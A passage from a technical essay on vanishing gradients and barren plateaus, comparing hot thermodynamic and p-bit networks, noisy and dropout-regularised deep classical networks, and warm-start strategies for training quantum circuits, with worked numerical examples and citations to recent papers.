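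This choice also determines how the slope depends on temperature. In a unit with only J₂x², the slope is 1/(2J₂) at every temperature. By the covariance rule, the slope is β times the variance of x, and the variance is kT/(2J₂), so the temperature cancels. It also cancels between any two units in a linear network, because their covariance is proportional to temperature. Heat makes the readings of such a network noisier but doesn't flatten the average response.

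When a unit's only energy term is J₄x⁴, its variance grows as the square root of the temperature, which is too slow to make up for the falling β. A hotter unit spends more time high on the steep walls of its energy well, where an input moves it less. The variance of a two-state unit can't grow. The table shows the effect of making each kind of unit 100 times hotter. Each unit starts in equilibrium with no input, and the two-state unit also has no field.

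| Kind of unit | Slope of the average | Readings needed to detect the same small change in input |
|---|---|---|
| Energy J₂x² | Unchanged | 100 times as many |
| Energy J₄x⁴ | One tenth | 1,000 times as many |
| Two states, +1 and −1 | One hundredth | 10,000 times as many |

Whitelam and Casert use both terms, with J₂ = J₄ = 1. At high temperatures x becomes large and the fourth-power term dominates, so the unit behaves like the one in the second row. Heat therefore flattens a thermodynamic computer less than it flattens a chain of p-bits, although the response still weakens with each hot nonlinear unit the signal passes through.

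### Training by selection

Whitelam and Casert trained their simulated computer with a genetic algorithm, which compares losses instead of calculating slopes. It starts with a population of computers with random parameters, then repeatedly keeps those with the lowest loss and copies them with small random changes.

The first task was to reproduce a cosine curve with a network of four layers of eight units at β = 10. The network's output at each point on the curve was the average of 1,000 runs. The nonlinear network learned the curve, while a network of purely linear units failed only because no setting of its parameters can produce a cosine. Failed training alone therefore doesn't show that heat has flattened the loss landscape.

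The network for handwritten digits had three layers of 32 units, again at β = 10. Each generation contained 48 networks, and each network processed 60,000 images 1,000 times. After more than 4,000 generations, which took about a day on 96 graphics processors, the best network classified about 93% of test images correctly. Once trained, it needed only about 20 runs per image to come close to this accuracy.

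A genetic algorithm makes no progress if sampling error hides the differences between losses. Its success here shows that the landscape was not too flat to train on at β = 10, at least with so many runs to average over. Whitelam and Casert didn't repeat the training over a range of temperatures, so we can't tell how much harder a hotter network would have been to train.

### Training on the path

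The gradient method that Whitelam introduced in 2025 uses a different kind of loss. The trainer chooses in advance the path that the units should follow for each image (a noiseless one, in this case) and asks how likely the computer would be to follow it. At each short time step Δt, the loss for one unit is

(actual change in x − change expected from the energy)² / (4μkTΔt).

The temperature appears only as a divisor, so for a fixed path, doubling it halves every slope and leaves the minimum where it was. Whitelam calculates the slopes on a digital computer, so a larger learning rate exactly makes up for the smaller slopes. The expected change is also linear in the biases and couplings, so the loss is a sum of squares with no separate local minima.

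Each unit has its own target at each step, so the slope for a coupling depends only on errors and states at the two units it joins, not on a product of many small factors as in the chain. Local losses help quantum circuits for a similar reason.

Whitelam trained 63,143 parameters this way in a computer whose own energy scale, J₂ = J₄, equaled kT. It classified 92.0% of handwritten digits correctly when averaged over ten runs, and 91.7% in single runs. Training is therefore possible under strong thermal noise, but this method needs a suitable path for every unit. The result doesn't show that a trainer could find the same parameters by measuring only the final output of a hot device.

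Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, used the same kind of loss to train a computer to produce images. The units start as a picture of a digit and drift into noise. Training adjusts the couplings so that the computer is likely to follow that path in reverse. Wang and Deng (2026), in *Online local learning for generative thermodynamic computing*, trained such a computer at kT = 0.1 with all its couplings starting at zero. The p-bit chain's loss has no slope at that starting point, but this computer's loss fell and levelled off within about 50 passes through the three training images.

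Wang and Deng also added artificial errors to the updates. Over a finite range of sizes, independent errors that averaged zero had little effect on the heat the trained computer released, while constant offsets and errors that persisted from one step to the next had much larger effects. They also found that the computer needs much finer precision to make the updates than to store the finished couplings. This precision matters wherever slopes are small, because an update smaller than the hardware's smallest step is lost unless the rounding is random. They kept the temperature fixed, so the tests don't show how temperature changes the slopes.

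### Tests at different temperatures

*Thermodynamic Networks* contains a formula with the same shape as the single-unit slope. In one of its designs, reservoirs of electrons exchange charge through quantum dots, tiny structures that let electrons through one at a time. For the simplest kind of channel, the conductance is

γ × f × (1 − f) / T,

where γ is the strength of the connection and f is the probability that a reservoir state at the dot's energy level is occupied. Written out, f(1 − f) is another sech² function. When the level lies at a fixed distance from the reservoir's potential, the conductance therefore vanishes in both the hot and the cold limits, with a maximum in between.

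A node's potential depends on the relative conductances of its channels, so if heat reduces them all equally, the node settles more slowly but at the same value. If the node also has a leak that doesn't depend on temperature, the leak has more influence on the potential as the channels weaken. The signal then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T at each hot node, and would decay exponentially with depth in a layered network. *Thermodynamic Networks* includes such leaks in its proof of what the networks can compute, but doesn't calculate this decay.

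Heat could also prevent training by limiting what the network can compute. To compute outputs that don't rise steadily with their inputs, the network needs some channels whose current falls as the driving potential rises. In the quantum-dot design, this requires f(1 − f) to differ enough between the two reservoirs. In a hot network with limited potentials, f(1 − f) approaches ¼ in both reservoirs, so the current no longer falls as the potential rises. The network cannot then compute, for instance, whether exactly one of two inputs is on. In the simulations, networks without channels of this kind stalled on this task with a loss above zero, even with exact gradients.

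The model describes average currents, with fluctuations left to future work. Its simulations measure losses and accuracy, but not gradient size at different temperatures.

Other studies changed the temperature after training and measured accuracy. *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* (2026) tested a network of coupled oscillators at five values of kT from 0 to 1, with ten noisy runs for each trained model. Single-run accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, on both datasets and for both training methods. For one method on handwritten digits, a little heat reproducibly improved the combined answer of ten runs. Whitelam and Casert trained a digit classifier at an energy scale of 10 kT and found that it worked about as well when the noise rose until that scale equaled kT. Its accuracy declined only with stronger noise.

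These tests show how well a network's parameters tolerate heat after training. A network can still classify correctly at a temperature where its gradients are too small for training, because the correct output only has to remain the largest. It can also lose accuracy while its gradients are still easy to measure.

Whitelam and Casert come closest to testing how the effect grows with depth. In their three-layer network, the signal weakened from the input layer to the output layer while the thermal noise remained. When they trained networks cold and then heated them, a nine-layer network failed at a lower noise level than a three-layer one, and they suggest the falling signal-to-noise ratio as the likely reason. This agrees with the direction of the chain formula, but two depths can't establish an exponential law, and the comparison measured accuracy rather than slopes. The case for exponentially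 vanishing slopes in hot classical networks therefore rests on the derivation for idealised two-state units in equilibrium, not on a measured decay with system size.

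## Noise and vanishing gradients in ordinary deep networks

In a hot chain of p-bits, each link multiplies the signal by a factor below one. Each layer of an ordinary deep network similarly multiplies the gradient by a factor, but designers can usually set these factors close to one. Noise complicates this, though often without shrinking the gradient.

### One factor per layer

Suppose each layer of a network has one unit, which multiplies its input by a weight w and then applies an activation function φ, such as tanh. A small change in one unit's output changes the next unit's output by w × φ′ times as much, where φ′ is the slope of φ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's weight contains one such factor for every later layer. If each factor is 0.9, the product is 0.005 after 50 layers and 0.00003 after 100. If each is 1.1, the product is 117 after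 50 layers and about 14,000 after 100, and the gradient explodes instead of vanishing.

In a wide network, many paths lead from each weight to the output. McClean and colleagues point out that random weights give these paths random signs, so their contributions largely cancel. What we can follow is the mean square of the gradient. If all layers are equally wide, each one multiplies it by

χ = σ² × (average of φ′²),

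where σ² is the variance of a weight times the number of inputs to a unit.

### Keeping the product near one

A rectifier, or ReLU, passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope is 1 for about half the inputs and 0 for the rest, so χ = σ²/2. With σ² = 1, fifty layers shrink a typical gradient by a factor of more than 30 million. With σ² = 2, known as He initialisation, χ is exactly 1. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits the combination of rectifiers, this kind of initialisation and residual connections with solving the vanishing gradient problem.

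A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer multiplies the gradient by 1 plus its own slope. If that slope is 0.01, fifty plain layers multiply the gradient by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but fifty residual layers multiply it by 1.6. The gradient can instead grow too large if each layer contributes too much. When the layers are random and each contributes as much as the connection around it, the gradient's mean square doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ over 100 layers. *On residual network depth* (2025) cites an analysis in which each layer's contribution has to shrink as one over the square root of the depth. For 100 layers, this reduces the factor of 10³⁰ to 2.7.

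Normalisation rescales the activations during training so they can't become very large or very small. Batch normalisation uses the statistics of a small batch of examples, and layer normalisation uses those of a single example. Careful initialisation can sometimes replace both. *Beyond Gaussian Initializations* (2025) fitted the starting weights to the activation function and intended depth, and trained a plain 100-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits without normalisation.

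Multiplying across layers still causes trouble in current language models. Some designs replace the single residual path with several parallel paths and let the network learn how to mix them at every layer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of these mixing steps amplified signals up to 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps. Its solution restricts each mixing step to weighted averages, using matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. A product of such matrices has the same property, so it stays bounded at any depth. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a newer model that uses a modified version of this method. The model also lowers the maximum factor on each layer's output from 2 to 1, because values above 1 could amplify the signal at layer after layer.

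### How deep a signal travels

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, asked how far information gets through a wide network with random weights. They followed two different inputs and calculated the correlation between the network's responses at each layer. If χ is below 1, the two responses become identical. If χ is above 1, even very similar inputs end up with clearly different responses. In both cases the correlation approaches its final value exponentially, and the remaining difference after l layers is proportional to

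exp(−l/ξ).

When χ is below 1, the depth scale is ξ = −1/ln χ, which gives about 9 layers for χ = 0.9, 100 for χ = 0.99 and 1,000 for χ = 0.999. It becomes infinite at χ = 1, the critical initialisation. Gradients vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1. Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this in random networks with 240 layers.

They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, where roughly 1/400 of the original difference remains. The limit did not visibly depend on the dataset, the optimiser or the length of training.

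Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) revise this picture in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. χ depends on the spread of a network's weights and the spread of its biases, and it equals 1 along a whole line of combinations. For a class of activation functions that includes tanh, they prove that inputs stay distinguishable at unlimited depth only at one end of this line. The proof covers networks much wider than they are deep. Even at that end, the gradient slowly shrinks. For tanh, a short calculation gives a mean-square factor of about 1 − 1/l at layer l, and these factors multiply to roughly 1/L over L layers. A hundred layers therefore reduce a typical gradient about tenfold, whereas a mean-square factor of 0.9 at every layer would reduce it about 200-fold. Using random rotations as weights, a popular refinement, makes the gradients more uniform but doesn't stop the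 decline.

### What dropout changes

Dropout is noise that designers add on purpose to stop the network from relying too heavily on particular units. During training, it switches off each unit with a fixed probability and scales up the remaining units to compensate.

A network given the same image twice responds identically at every layer, unless dropout switches off different units each time. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that, because of this difference, even a tiny amount of dropout removes the critical point, so ξ stays finite whatever the initial weights. In their experiments, switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

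According to the theory, the gradient for a single example keeps its size near the old critical point, but gradients for different examples agree less and less in the early layers. This loss of agreement, rather than vanishing gradients, limits the trainable depth. The two explanations predict different depths, and the experiments matched the one based on agreement.

The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio depends on the correlation r between two examples' gradients. We have to average about 1/r gradients before the part they share is as large as the random remainder. If r falls as exp(−L/ξ), where L is the network's depth and ξ is the depth scale, a network six depth scales deep needs about 400 examples per update, and one twelve depth scales deep needs about 160,000. This count is rough, but it shows how noise can make training exponentially harder with depth even though each example's gradient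 stays large.

The theory relies on Schoenholz and colleagues' doubtful assumption that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although real training uses the same weights for both. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) reports experiments with shared weights in which the same depth scale governed both single gradients and pairs of gradients. Dropout may therefore affect the size of gradients more than the theory suggests.

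### Noisy rectifier networks

The 2016 theory didn't cover rectifiers, whose outputs can grow without limit. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to rectifiers and to other kinds of noise.

They found no critical initialisation for additive noise, which adds a random number to each activation. With σ² = 2 and noise of variance 0.1, every layer adds 0.2 to the variance of the signal, which grows from 1 to 21 over 100 layers. Smaller weights keep the variance bounded, but the input's share of it then shrinks with depth until mostly noise is left. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) also found that additive noise reduces the accuracy of trained networks more than multiplicative noise of the same intensity, though that comparison does not involve gradients.

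Multiplicative noise, such as dropout, does allow a critical initialisation. If each unit stays on with probability p, the critical value is σ² = 2p. With the usual σ² = 2 and p = 0.6, the variance grows by two thirds at every layer and exceeds the largest 32-bit number after about 174 layers.

The corrected weights keep the signal's size stable, but different inputs still become indistinguishable. The formulas in the 2018 paper give these depth scales:

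| Share of units kept | Depth scale ξ (layers) | Six depth scales (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 14 | 85 |
| 0.99 | 6.2 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 |

Pretorius and colleagues trained networks with different depths and amounts of dropout and found that 6ξ roughly marked where performance on new data became poor. The rule applies to plain networks without residual connections.

*Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) includes dropout in the backward pass and finds that the gradient for a single example keeps its size at the corrected initialisation, as Schoenholz and colleagues had found. Dropout removes the gradient of every unit that is off and multiplies the others by 1/p, which raises the mean square of the gradients by a factor of 1/p. This cancels the factor of p that each layer otherwise contributes. The 2018 paper leaves dropout out of the backward pass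 and so concludes that gradients vanish. With p = 0.6, their mean square would be multiplied by about 10⁻²² over 100 layers. Pretorius and colleagues suggested preventing this by making each layer wider than the last by a factor of 1/p, which is therefore unnecessary.

Fernandez Sarmiento also calculated that, for weak dropout at the critical point, reducing dropout a thousandfold extends the depth scale about 32 times for smooth activation functions such as tanh, but only about ten times for rectifiers. For the same average amount of dropout, the depth scale is longest when a few layers contain all of it. Putting those layers near the input exposes more of the network to the noise. In a six-layer network that classified photographs, moving a block of three dropout layers from the input end to the output end lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 39.5%.

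All these theories describe networks before training. When Fernandez Sarmiento trained a twelve-layer network with very weak dropout, the average correlation between different images at the last layer fell from 0.90 to 0.76. Training had made the images easier to tell apart, a change that the theory for random weights can't predict.

In networks shallow enough to train with dropout, the exact initialisation matters little. Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 12,000 trained rectifier networks in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* and found no significant difference in performance over a wide range of starting weights. Only very small or very large weights did worse than the critical initialisation.

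### Recurrent networks that learn to switch off

Noise can also change which solution has the lowest loss. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, studied a network whose units feed back into one another over time, with random noise in each unit. The network has to keep a memory of its input that fades at a set rate.

They assume that training starts from small weights. The weights then line up with the least noisy direction in the network, and three numbers are enough to describe what follows: the input weight u, the output weight v and the rate c at which the memory fades. The strength of the memory is uv, which should be 1. The loss is the sum of three parts:

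- The mismatch between the network's average output and the target.
- The noise in the output, σ²v²/(4c), where σ² now stands for the noise level.
- A penalty on large weights, (κ/2)(u² + v²), known as regularisation.

Without the penalty, training can make the noise matter very little by making u very large and v very small while keeping uv close to 1. With the penalty, a large u raises the loss too much. For κ = 0.2 and a target rate of 1, the best value of uv is 0.48 without noise and 0.23 at a noise level of 1. At noise levels of about 2.15 and above, the best value is zero, so training removes the useful signal and the network's output no longer depends on its input.

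The slope here can be steep, so this is not a plateau. At a noise level of 4, with u, v and c all equal to 1, the loss is 1.2 and its slope with respect to v is 2.2. If u and v fall to zero, the loss drops to 0.25, because a network with no output misses the target completely but adds no noise. Gradient descent correctly finds this minimum, but the minimum is useless. Reducing the noise or the penalty would help, but measuring the slope more precisely or starting from a better point would not. For small κ, halving the penalty roughly doubles the noise that the network can tolerate.

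The point u = v = 0 has zero slope at every noise level. Below the critical noise level it is a saddle, so small weights can grow away from it, and above that level it becomes the minimum. Training near the critical level is slow because the slopes around this point are small, but those slopes don't shrink as the network gains units.

If u and v are fixed at 1, training can't shrink the output weight, and a noise level of 3 or more makes c grow without limit, so the network forgets its input almost immediately. Vastola and Rajan derived this for a linear network with a random input and a single time scale to learn. It is still unknown whether practical recurrent networks have the same sharp transition.

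### Slopes in classical and quantum networks

In classical networks, the exponential decay comes from depth, while width has a much milder effect. Liu and colleagues calculate that the mean-square effect of one unit on the output falls in proportion to 1/width, so making layers a thousand times wider reduces it a thousandfold. On a noise-free quantum plateau where each qubit halves the variance, ten extra qubits reduce the variance by about the same factor. Wide networks also have enough weights to make up for the small slopes, as in lazy training. McClean and colleagues explain the quantum case with paths too. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of gates, and their signs are random, but because the quantum state has a fixed length, the gradient levels off at a value set by the number of qubits.

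Noise-induced plateaus depend mainly on depth, as *A Leap among Quantum Computing and Quantum Neural Networks* (2021) points out, so they are closer to the vanishing gradients of classical networks. But if each layer of a classical network multiplies the gradient by 0.9, larger weights can bring that factor back to one, whereas quantum gates can't undo the shrinking caused by depolarising noise.

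Classical computers can also calculate small gradients more precisely than quantum devices can measure them. McClean and colleagues note that a classical network with very small gradients may still train if the gradients are consistent enough from batch to batch. 32-bit arithmetic can represent a slope of 10⁻²⁰, but a quantum device would need about 10⁴⁰ shots to detect it. Dropout creates some of the same difficulty in classical networks, because each random choice of units gives a different gradient and training has to average over many of them.

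Residual connections and normalisation, which counter vanishing gradients in classical networks, cannot be applied directly to quantum circuits. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the no-cloning theorem, by which no device can copy an unknown quantum state. A residual connection requires copying because it sends the signal both through a layer and around it.

"Barren plateau" is a fair description of only some classical networks. Liu and colleagues consider classical vanishing gradients fundamentally different from the quantum problem because they build up layer by layer, whereas the suppression in a random circuit affects every angle. In a deep network with poorly chosen weights, the early layers have exponentially small slopes, but the last layers usually remain trainable. Such a network does not meet the strict definition of a barren plateau, which requires every slope to vanish, but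 it meets the broader one if we measure system size in layers. The hot chain of p-bits is closer to a barren plateau because the slopes vanish for all its couplings. The term is misleading for dropout, which mainly makes gradients inconsistent, and wrong for the noisy recurrent network, whose loss slopes clearly towards a useless solution.

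## Why a start near a solution can find a slope

On a noise-free barren plateau, a tiny share of the settings can still have slopes of ordinary size. A warm start, meaning one near a good solution, puts training in such a region. This helps only if we can get close to the region without searching the plateau.

### A usable slope in the product example

The product loss has its minimum where all n angles are zero. Suppose we start nearby, with every angle at the same small value δ. The slope with respect to any one angle is then

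½ sin δ × (cos²(δ/2))ⁿ⁻¹.

Now let δ = 1/√n. The sine is about 1/√n, and each factor in the brackets is about 1 − 1/(4n), so n − 1 of them multiply to about 0.78. This gives

slope ≈ 0.39/√n.

At 50 qubits, δ is about 8 degrees and the slope is 0.055. By the sampling formula, detecting that slope takes about 330 readings. The number is about 6.6n for n qubits, so doubling the number of qubits only doubles the readings needed for each slope.

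The start has to be closer to the solution in larger circuits, though. If every angle δ stays at half a radian (29 degrees), the slope is 0.011 at 50 qubits but only 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 500. Close to the minimum, the loss depends on the sum of the squared angles, nδ², which stays the same in a larger circuit only if δ shrinks as 1/√n.

Random search will almost never land this close, but a rough guess for each angle is enough. Even with 5,000 qubits, each guess only needs to be accurate to about 0.8 degrees.

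### How large the region is

Mhiri, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying account of warm start guarantees for patches of quantum landscapes*, proved a similar result for nearly all the circuits in common use. They take any point where the loss has noticeable curvature in at least one parameter, meaning a second derivative that shrinks no faster than polynomially in n. Around this point they draw a box in which each parameter can vary by up to r in either direction. If the circuit has m independent parameters and r shrinks as 1/√m times some power of 1/n, the variance of the loss inside the box is at least of order r⁴. The box's width and the variance therefore shrink only polynomially.

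The proof relies on quantum losses being smooth, so their curvature can't disappear abruptly. For example, with a single parameter θ and the loss ½aθ², the loss has variance a²r⁴/45 when θ is chosen at random between −r and r. In the product example at 50 qubits, the loss typically varies by about 0.01 inside a box with r = 1/√n.

The region around the best solution usually has a slope that training can find. For their guarantee, Mhiri and colleagues require the lowest possible value of the measured quantity to be separated from the next lowest by a gap that isn't exponentially small. The circuit must also be able to come close to the lowest value, and the gate nearest the input must change the starting state. When several gates share a parameter, the guaranteed region is generally smaller, because adjusting that parameter changes the state faster.

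They also proved an upper limit for circuits whose number of parameters is proportional to n. A box of half-width r fills a fraction (r/π)ᵐ of a landscape in which each angle runs from −π to π. If the mean-square variation over the whole landscape is 1/bⁿ, it can't exceed

(1/bⁿ) × (π/r)ᵐ

inside the box, or the box alone would push the overall figure too high. With one angle per qubit and b = 8/3, as in the product example, this is exponentially small for every r above 67.5 degrees. In that example we can go further, because the average of cos⁴(θ/2) is below 1 over any fixed range of angles, so a box of any fixed width becomes exponentially flat as qubits are added.

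Mhiri and colleagues conjecture that this holds for every landscape with a plateau. They simulated four families of circuits, mostly with 8 to 16 qubits, and in each the box with the greatest variance became narrower as they added parameters. They conclude that a method for choosing starting points is probably inadequate unless the points it chooses get closer to the solution as the problem grows.

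This creates a difficulty for one of the originally proposed uses of these circuits, which was to prepare approximate solutions for other quantum algorithms to refine. If training has to start from a good approximate solution, someone still has to find that solution first.

### A slope is not yet a good start

A common choice is to start with every angle close to zero, which in many circuits makes the gates cancel or do nothing. Mhiri and colleagues point out that some combinations of circuit and loss have no slope there, and that even when there is a slope, the best solution may be far away.

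For example, Lerch, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *IQP Born Machines under Data-dependent and Agnostic Initialization Strategies*, trained circuits to produce bit strings with the same statistics as a data set, and extended the curvature guarantee to the loss for this task. With all angles at zero, their circuit always produces the string of all zeros. This point has enough curvature to satisfy the theorem, but it is a local maximum of the loss. In simulations with 150 qubits and genetic data, they got better results by choosing starting angles that matched simple statistics of the data. Training from those angles also converged faster than training from a start where all strings were equally likely.

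### Changing the problem in small steps

One way to stay near a solution is to start with an easy problem and change it gradually. The angles that solve each version become the starting angles for the next.

Puig, Drudis and colleagues (2024), in *Variational quantum simulation*, studied this for circuits that imitate a quantum system as it evolves. In each round, the system evolves for a short time and the circuit is retrained to match the new state. The loss is one minus the overlap between the circuit's state and the target. They proved that if the old state overlaps the new target by at least ½, the variance of the loss over a box of half-width about 1/√M around the old angles is at least of order 1/M, where M is the number of parameters.

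They also proved that the loss is approximately convex, or bowl-shaped, inside a much smaller box, so it has no serious local traps there. The guaranteed half-width of this box shrinks as 1/M². For M = 1,000 parameters, 1/√M is about 0.03 and 1/M² is one millionth, ignoring other factors. In practice, training seemed to work with larger time steps than the proofs allow.

These guarantees require a known target state. Often we want the ground state of a system, its state of lowest energy, and know only how to measure the energy. Puig, Casas and colleagues (2026), in *Warm Starts, Cold States*, adapted the stepwise method to this case. They write the energy as

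H(x) = H₀ + x × H₁,

where the ground state of H₀ is already known or easy to find. They train the circuit at a small value of x, raise x a little, and train again from the angles they have just found.

Their guarantee depends on the energy gap, the difference between the lowest energy and the next one. Let S be the difference between the highest and lowest energies of H(x), and S₁ the same difference for H₁. Apart from constant factors, the conditions are

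change in x ≤ gap / (S₁ + M × S)

r² ≤ gap / (M × (S + gap)).

The previous round must also have come reasonably close to the ground state, and the first gate must appreciably change the starting state. The variance of the loss in the box is then at least of order r⁴. The steps must be small when the gap is small, because a slight change in x can then produce a very different ground state.

These conditions are strict. One model that Puig, Casas and colleagues use is a ring of spins, or tiny magnets, in a field, with an interaction that grows with x. With 16 spins, the circuit has 1,024 angles, and at x = 0 the gap is 2 and S is 32. If we ignore the constants, the formulas allow steps in x of only about 0.00006 and a box extending 0.4 degrees either way. They call the limit on the step size loose, and in their simulation x was already 0.2 at the second step. The most useful box also shrank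 more slowly than the theorem requires, roughly as M to the power −0.27 instead of −0.5.

They then tested complete training runs on two chains of 16 spins, using circuits of 16 layers and adding the sampling error of 10,000 shots to each energy estimate. In the XY chain, where x changes the balance between two kinds of interaction, training followed the exact ground-state energy over the whole tested range of x. In the Ising chain, where x is the strength of a magnetic field, training failed to find the ground state near x = 1.

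### When the best minimum jumps

At x = 1 in the Ising chain, two energy levels cross, and the state that had the second-lowest energy becomes the ground state. A landscape with a single angle can show the effect:

L(θ) = −cos 2θ − (1 − x) cos θ

At x = 0.8, the loss is −1.2 at θ = 0 and −0.8 at θ = 180 degrees. At x = 1.2, the two values have swapped. But θ = 0 is still a local minimum, and the loss rises to about 1 between it and the better minimum at 180 degrees. Gradient descent that has followed θ = 0 from the beginning will stay there. Puig, Casas and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the Ising chain, where training kept following the old state after it stopped being the ground state. They attribute this to the local search, not to a plateau or sampling error, so more shots would not have helped.

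Puig, Drudis and colleagues found such jumps in a simulated 10-qubit system. After a time step of only 0.04, the best minimum was about 0.8 radians away in at least one angle. This new minimum was only slightly better than the old one at first, but its advantage grew with longer time steps.

When the minimum jumps, training can sometimes reach the new one without crossing the plateau. In one 10-qubit example, an optimiser that used exact slopes did so along a path where the slopes were about 10⁻³, compared with an average of about 10⁻⁶ across the landscape. Puig, Drudis and colleagues call such a path a fertile valley, and estimate that following this one on a real device would take around a million shots. They found no such path for some other jumps.

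Nobody knows how common these valleys are in larger systems. They can't exist in every case under the usual assumptions about computational difficulty, because finding ground states is hard in general, even for quantum computers. Puig, Casas and colleagues suggest following several low-energy states at once, or choosing a different sequence of problems that avoids the crossing.

### Earlier tests: growing and copying circuits

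Researchers were already trying to avoid random starts before these guarantees existed. In 2020, Skolik and colleagues tested layerwise training, which begins with a shallow circuit and adds layers during training. The new angles start at zero, and older layers stay fixed while the newest ones are trained. Once the circuit is complete, training alternates between its two halves.

A simulated circuit with 8 qubits and 21 layers learned to distinguish handwritten sixes from nines. The simulations compared layerwise training with training all the layers together, both starting from zero. Each average came from only 10 measurements, and each setting had 100 runs. More than 70% of the layerwise runs reached an accuracy of 65%, compared with fewer than 30% of the runs that trained all the layers together. The best accuracy in any run was only about 73%, while guessing gives 50%.

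Since both methods started from zero, the difference arose during training. An average of ten measurements, each +1 or −1, has an error of about 0.3, and noisy updates to all the angles at once can move the circuit onto the plateau. When this happened in Skolik and colleagues' experiments, a run's test error jumped suddenly and the run did not recover. Layerwise training changes fewer angles at a time. With exact slopes, the two methods needed about the same number of circuit runs, so layerwise training had the advantage because it was less sensitive to sampling error.

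A different approach, from 2021, copies angles from a small problem to a larger one. In *Mitigating Barren Plateaus with Transfer-learning-inspired Parameter Initializations*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated six tasks with circuits of up to eight qubits. For each method, they counted the training runs needed to get 100 results within chemical accuracy of the exact ground-state energy.

Liu, Sun and colleagues saw the largest gain when they trained a four-qubit circuit on a two-atom hydrogen molecule and used its angles in a six-qubit circuit for a chain of three atoms. Random starts needed 634 runs, a success rate of 16%. Copying the angles into both halves of the larger circuit reduced this to 372 runs, and copying them only into the second half, with the first left random, reduced it to 291. They suggest that the random part may help training escape local minima inherited from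 the small problem.

In a magnetic chain known as the XXZ model, random starts took 240 runs and copied angles took 130 to 160. The other tasks left less room for improvement. For an eight-qubit Ising chain, for instance, random starts needed 111 runs to succeed 100 times, and copied angles needed 102 to 105. Copied angles also gave larger gradients in the tasks where gradients were reported, but these circuits are too small to show how the benefit changes with size.

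Liu, Sun and colleagues expect copying to work best when the large system consists of similar, weakly interacting parts, because its ground state is then close to a set of copies of the small system's. Even then, small mismatches multiply. If each connection between parts reduces the overlap with the true ground state by 5%, fourteen connections bring it below ½, the minimum that the guarantee for overlap losses requires. So copying a solution unchanged into ever larger systems may leave the start too far from the true ground state.

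### Many slopes lead to poor solutions

Away from the plateau, usually only one term of a loss differs from its average, as described earlier. Nemkov, Kiktenko and Fedorov (2024), in *Barren plateaus are swamped with traps*, explain how this creates traps. Suppose a loss has 200 terms, each with a minimum of −1. At certain settings, one term reaches −1 while the other 199 stay on their own plateaus near zero. The total is about −1, and every small change either raises the term at −1 or has almost no effect. Training stops there even if a solution near −200 exists elsewhere.

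They proved that such points are approximate local minima, provided the remaining terms stay flat once training has fixed the angles that affect the first term. The proof covers a class of circuits that includes most common designs, and they argue that the condition usually holds. The number of traps grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

Some traps satisfy several terms, but Nemkov and colleagues expect few to satisfy many terms. Satisfying a term fixes about half of the angles that are still free, so with 1,000 angles, almost none are free after about ten terms. Simulations with up to ten qubits were broadly consistent with this halving.

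The slopes around a trap can be steep, so an initial gradient is poor evidence that a start is good. A warm start avoids this problem only if it is close to a good solution, and the curvature guarantee alone doesn't ensure that.

In *Exponentially many initializations to avoid barren plateaus*, Kulshrestha, Puig and colleagues (2026) studied circuits of single-qubit rotations separated by diagonal entangling gates, such as controlled-Z, with a loss made of local terms. Each angle starts close to either 0 or 180 degrees, with a random spread of about 1/√L for L layers. They proved that every combination of these two centres avoids the plateau, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional angle.

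A start near a solution can find a slope partly because the randomness of a start depends on how widely its angles vary, not on where they are centred. Averaging over angles within r of any centre multiplies the affected parts of the measured quantity by sin(r)/r per gate. If 2,000 gates each contribute this factor, the product is 0.85 for r = 1/√2,000 but about 10⁻¹⁵⁰ for r = 1 radian. Kulshrestha and colleagues use this product as a quick test of a starting method, but they stress that passing it doesn't guarantee trainability, which also depends on the input state and the loss.

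They then trained circuits with 10 to 16 qubits on the graph-division problem MaxCut. At 16 qubits, 256 rotations each had two possible centres, giving about 10⁷⁷ combinations. Every run used exact gradient descent with the same settings, so for a given graph only the start differed. The final losses varied widely, and for several sizes they clustered around different values.

In this problem, if the angles sit exactly at their centres, measuring each qubit gives a definite 0 or 1, so choosing the centres already chooses a division of the graph. A 16-node graph has 32,768 possible divisions, and choosing the best of them is the original problem. Kulshrestha and colleagues conclude that smart initialisation replaces the problem of finding a slope with that of choosing among many regions that have one. They suspect that starts prepared by classical methods could face a similar choice, but leave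 open how much the resulting solutions would differ.

### Can an ordinary computer do the same work?

Another objection is that the circuits we can prove trainable may not need a quantum computer. Many designs avoid a plateau by confining the circuit to a small part of its exponentially large space, where an ordinary computer can often simulate it. The product example is an extreme case, since we can calculate its loss by hand.

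Warm starts let the optimiser search the whole space, but the guarantees apply only in small regions, where similar classical shortcuts exist. Near zero angles, many circuits create little entanglement or stay close to circuits that classical methods handle well. More generally, a simple formula can approximate a smooth loss in a small region. With 1,000 parameters, a formula that includes all slopes and second derivatives has about half a million coefficients, and this number grows with the square of the number of parameters, not exponentially. Mhiri and colleagues report that every small region with a proven polynomial bound on the variance allows a classical surrogate, a model of the loss that an ordinary computer can use for training.

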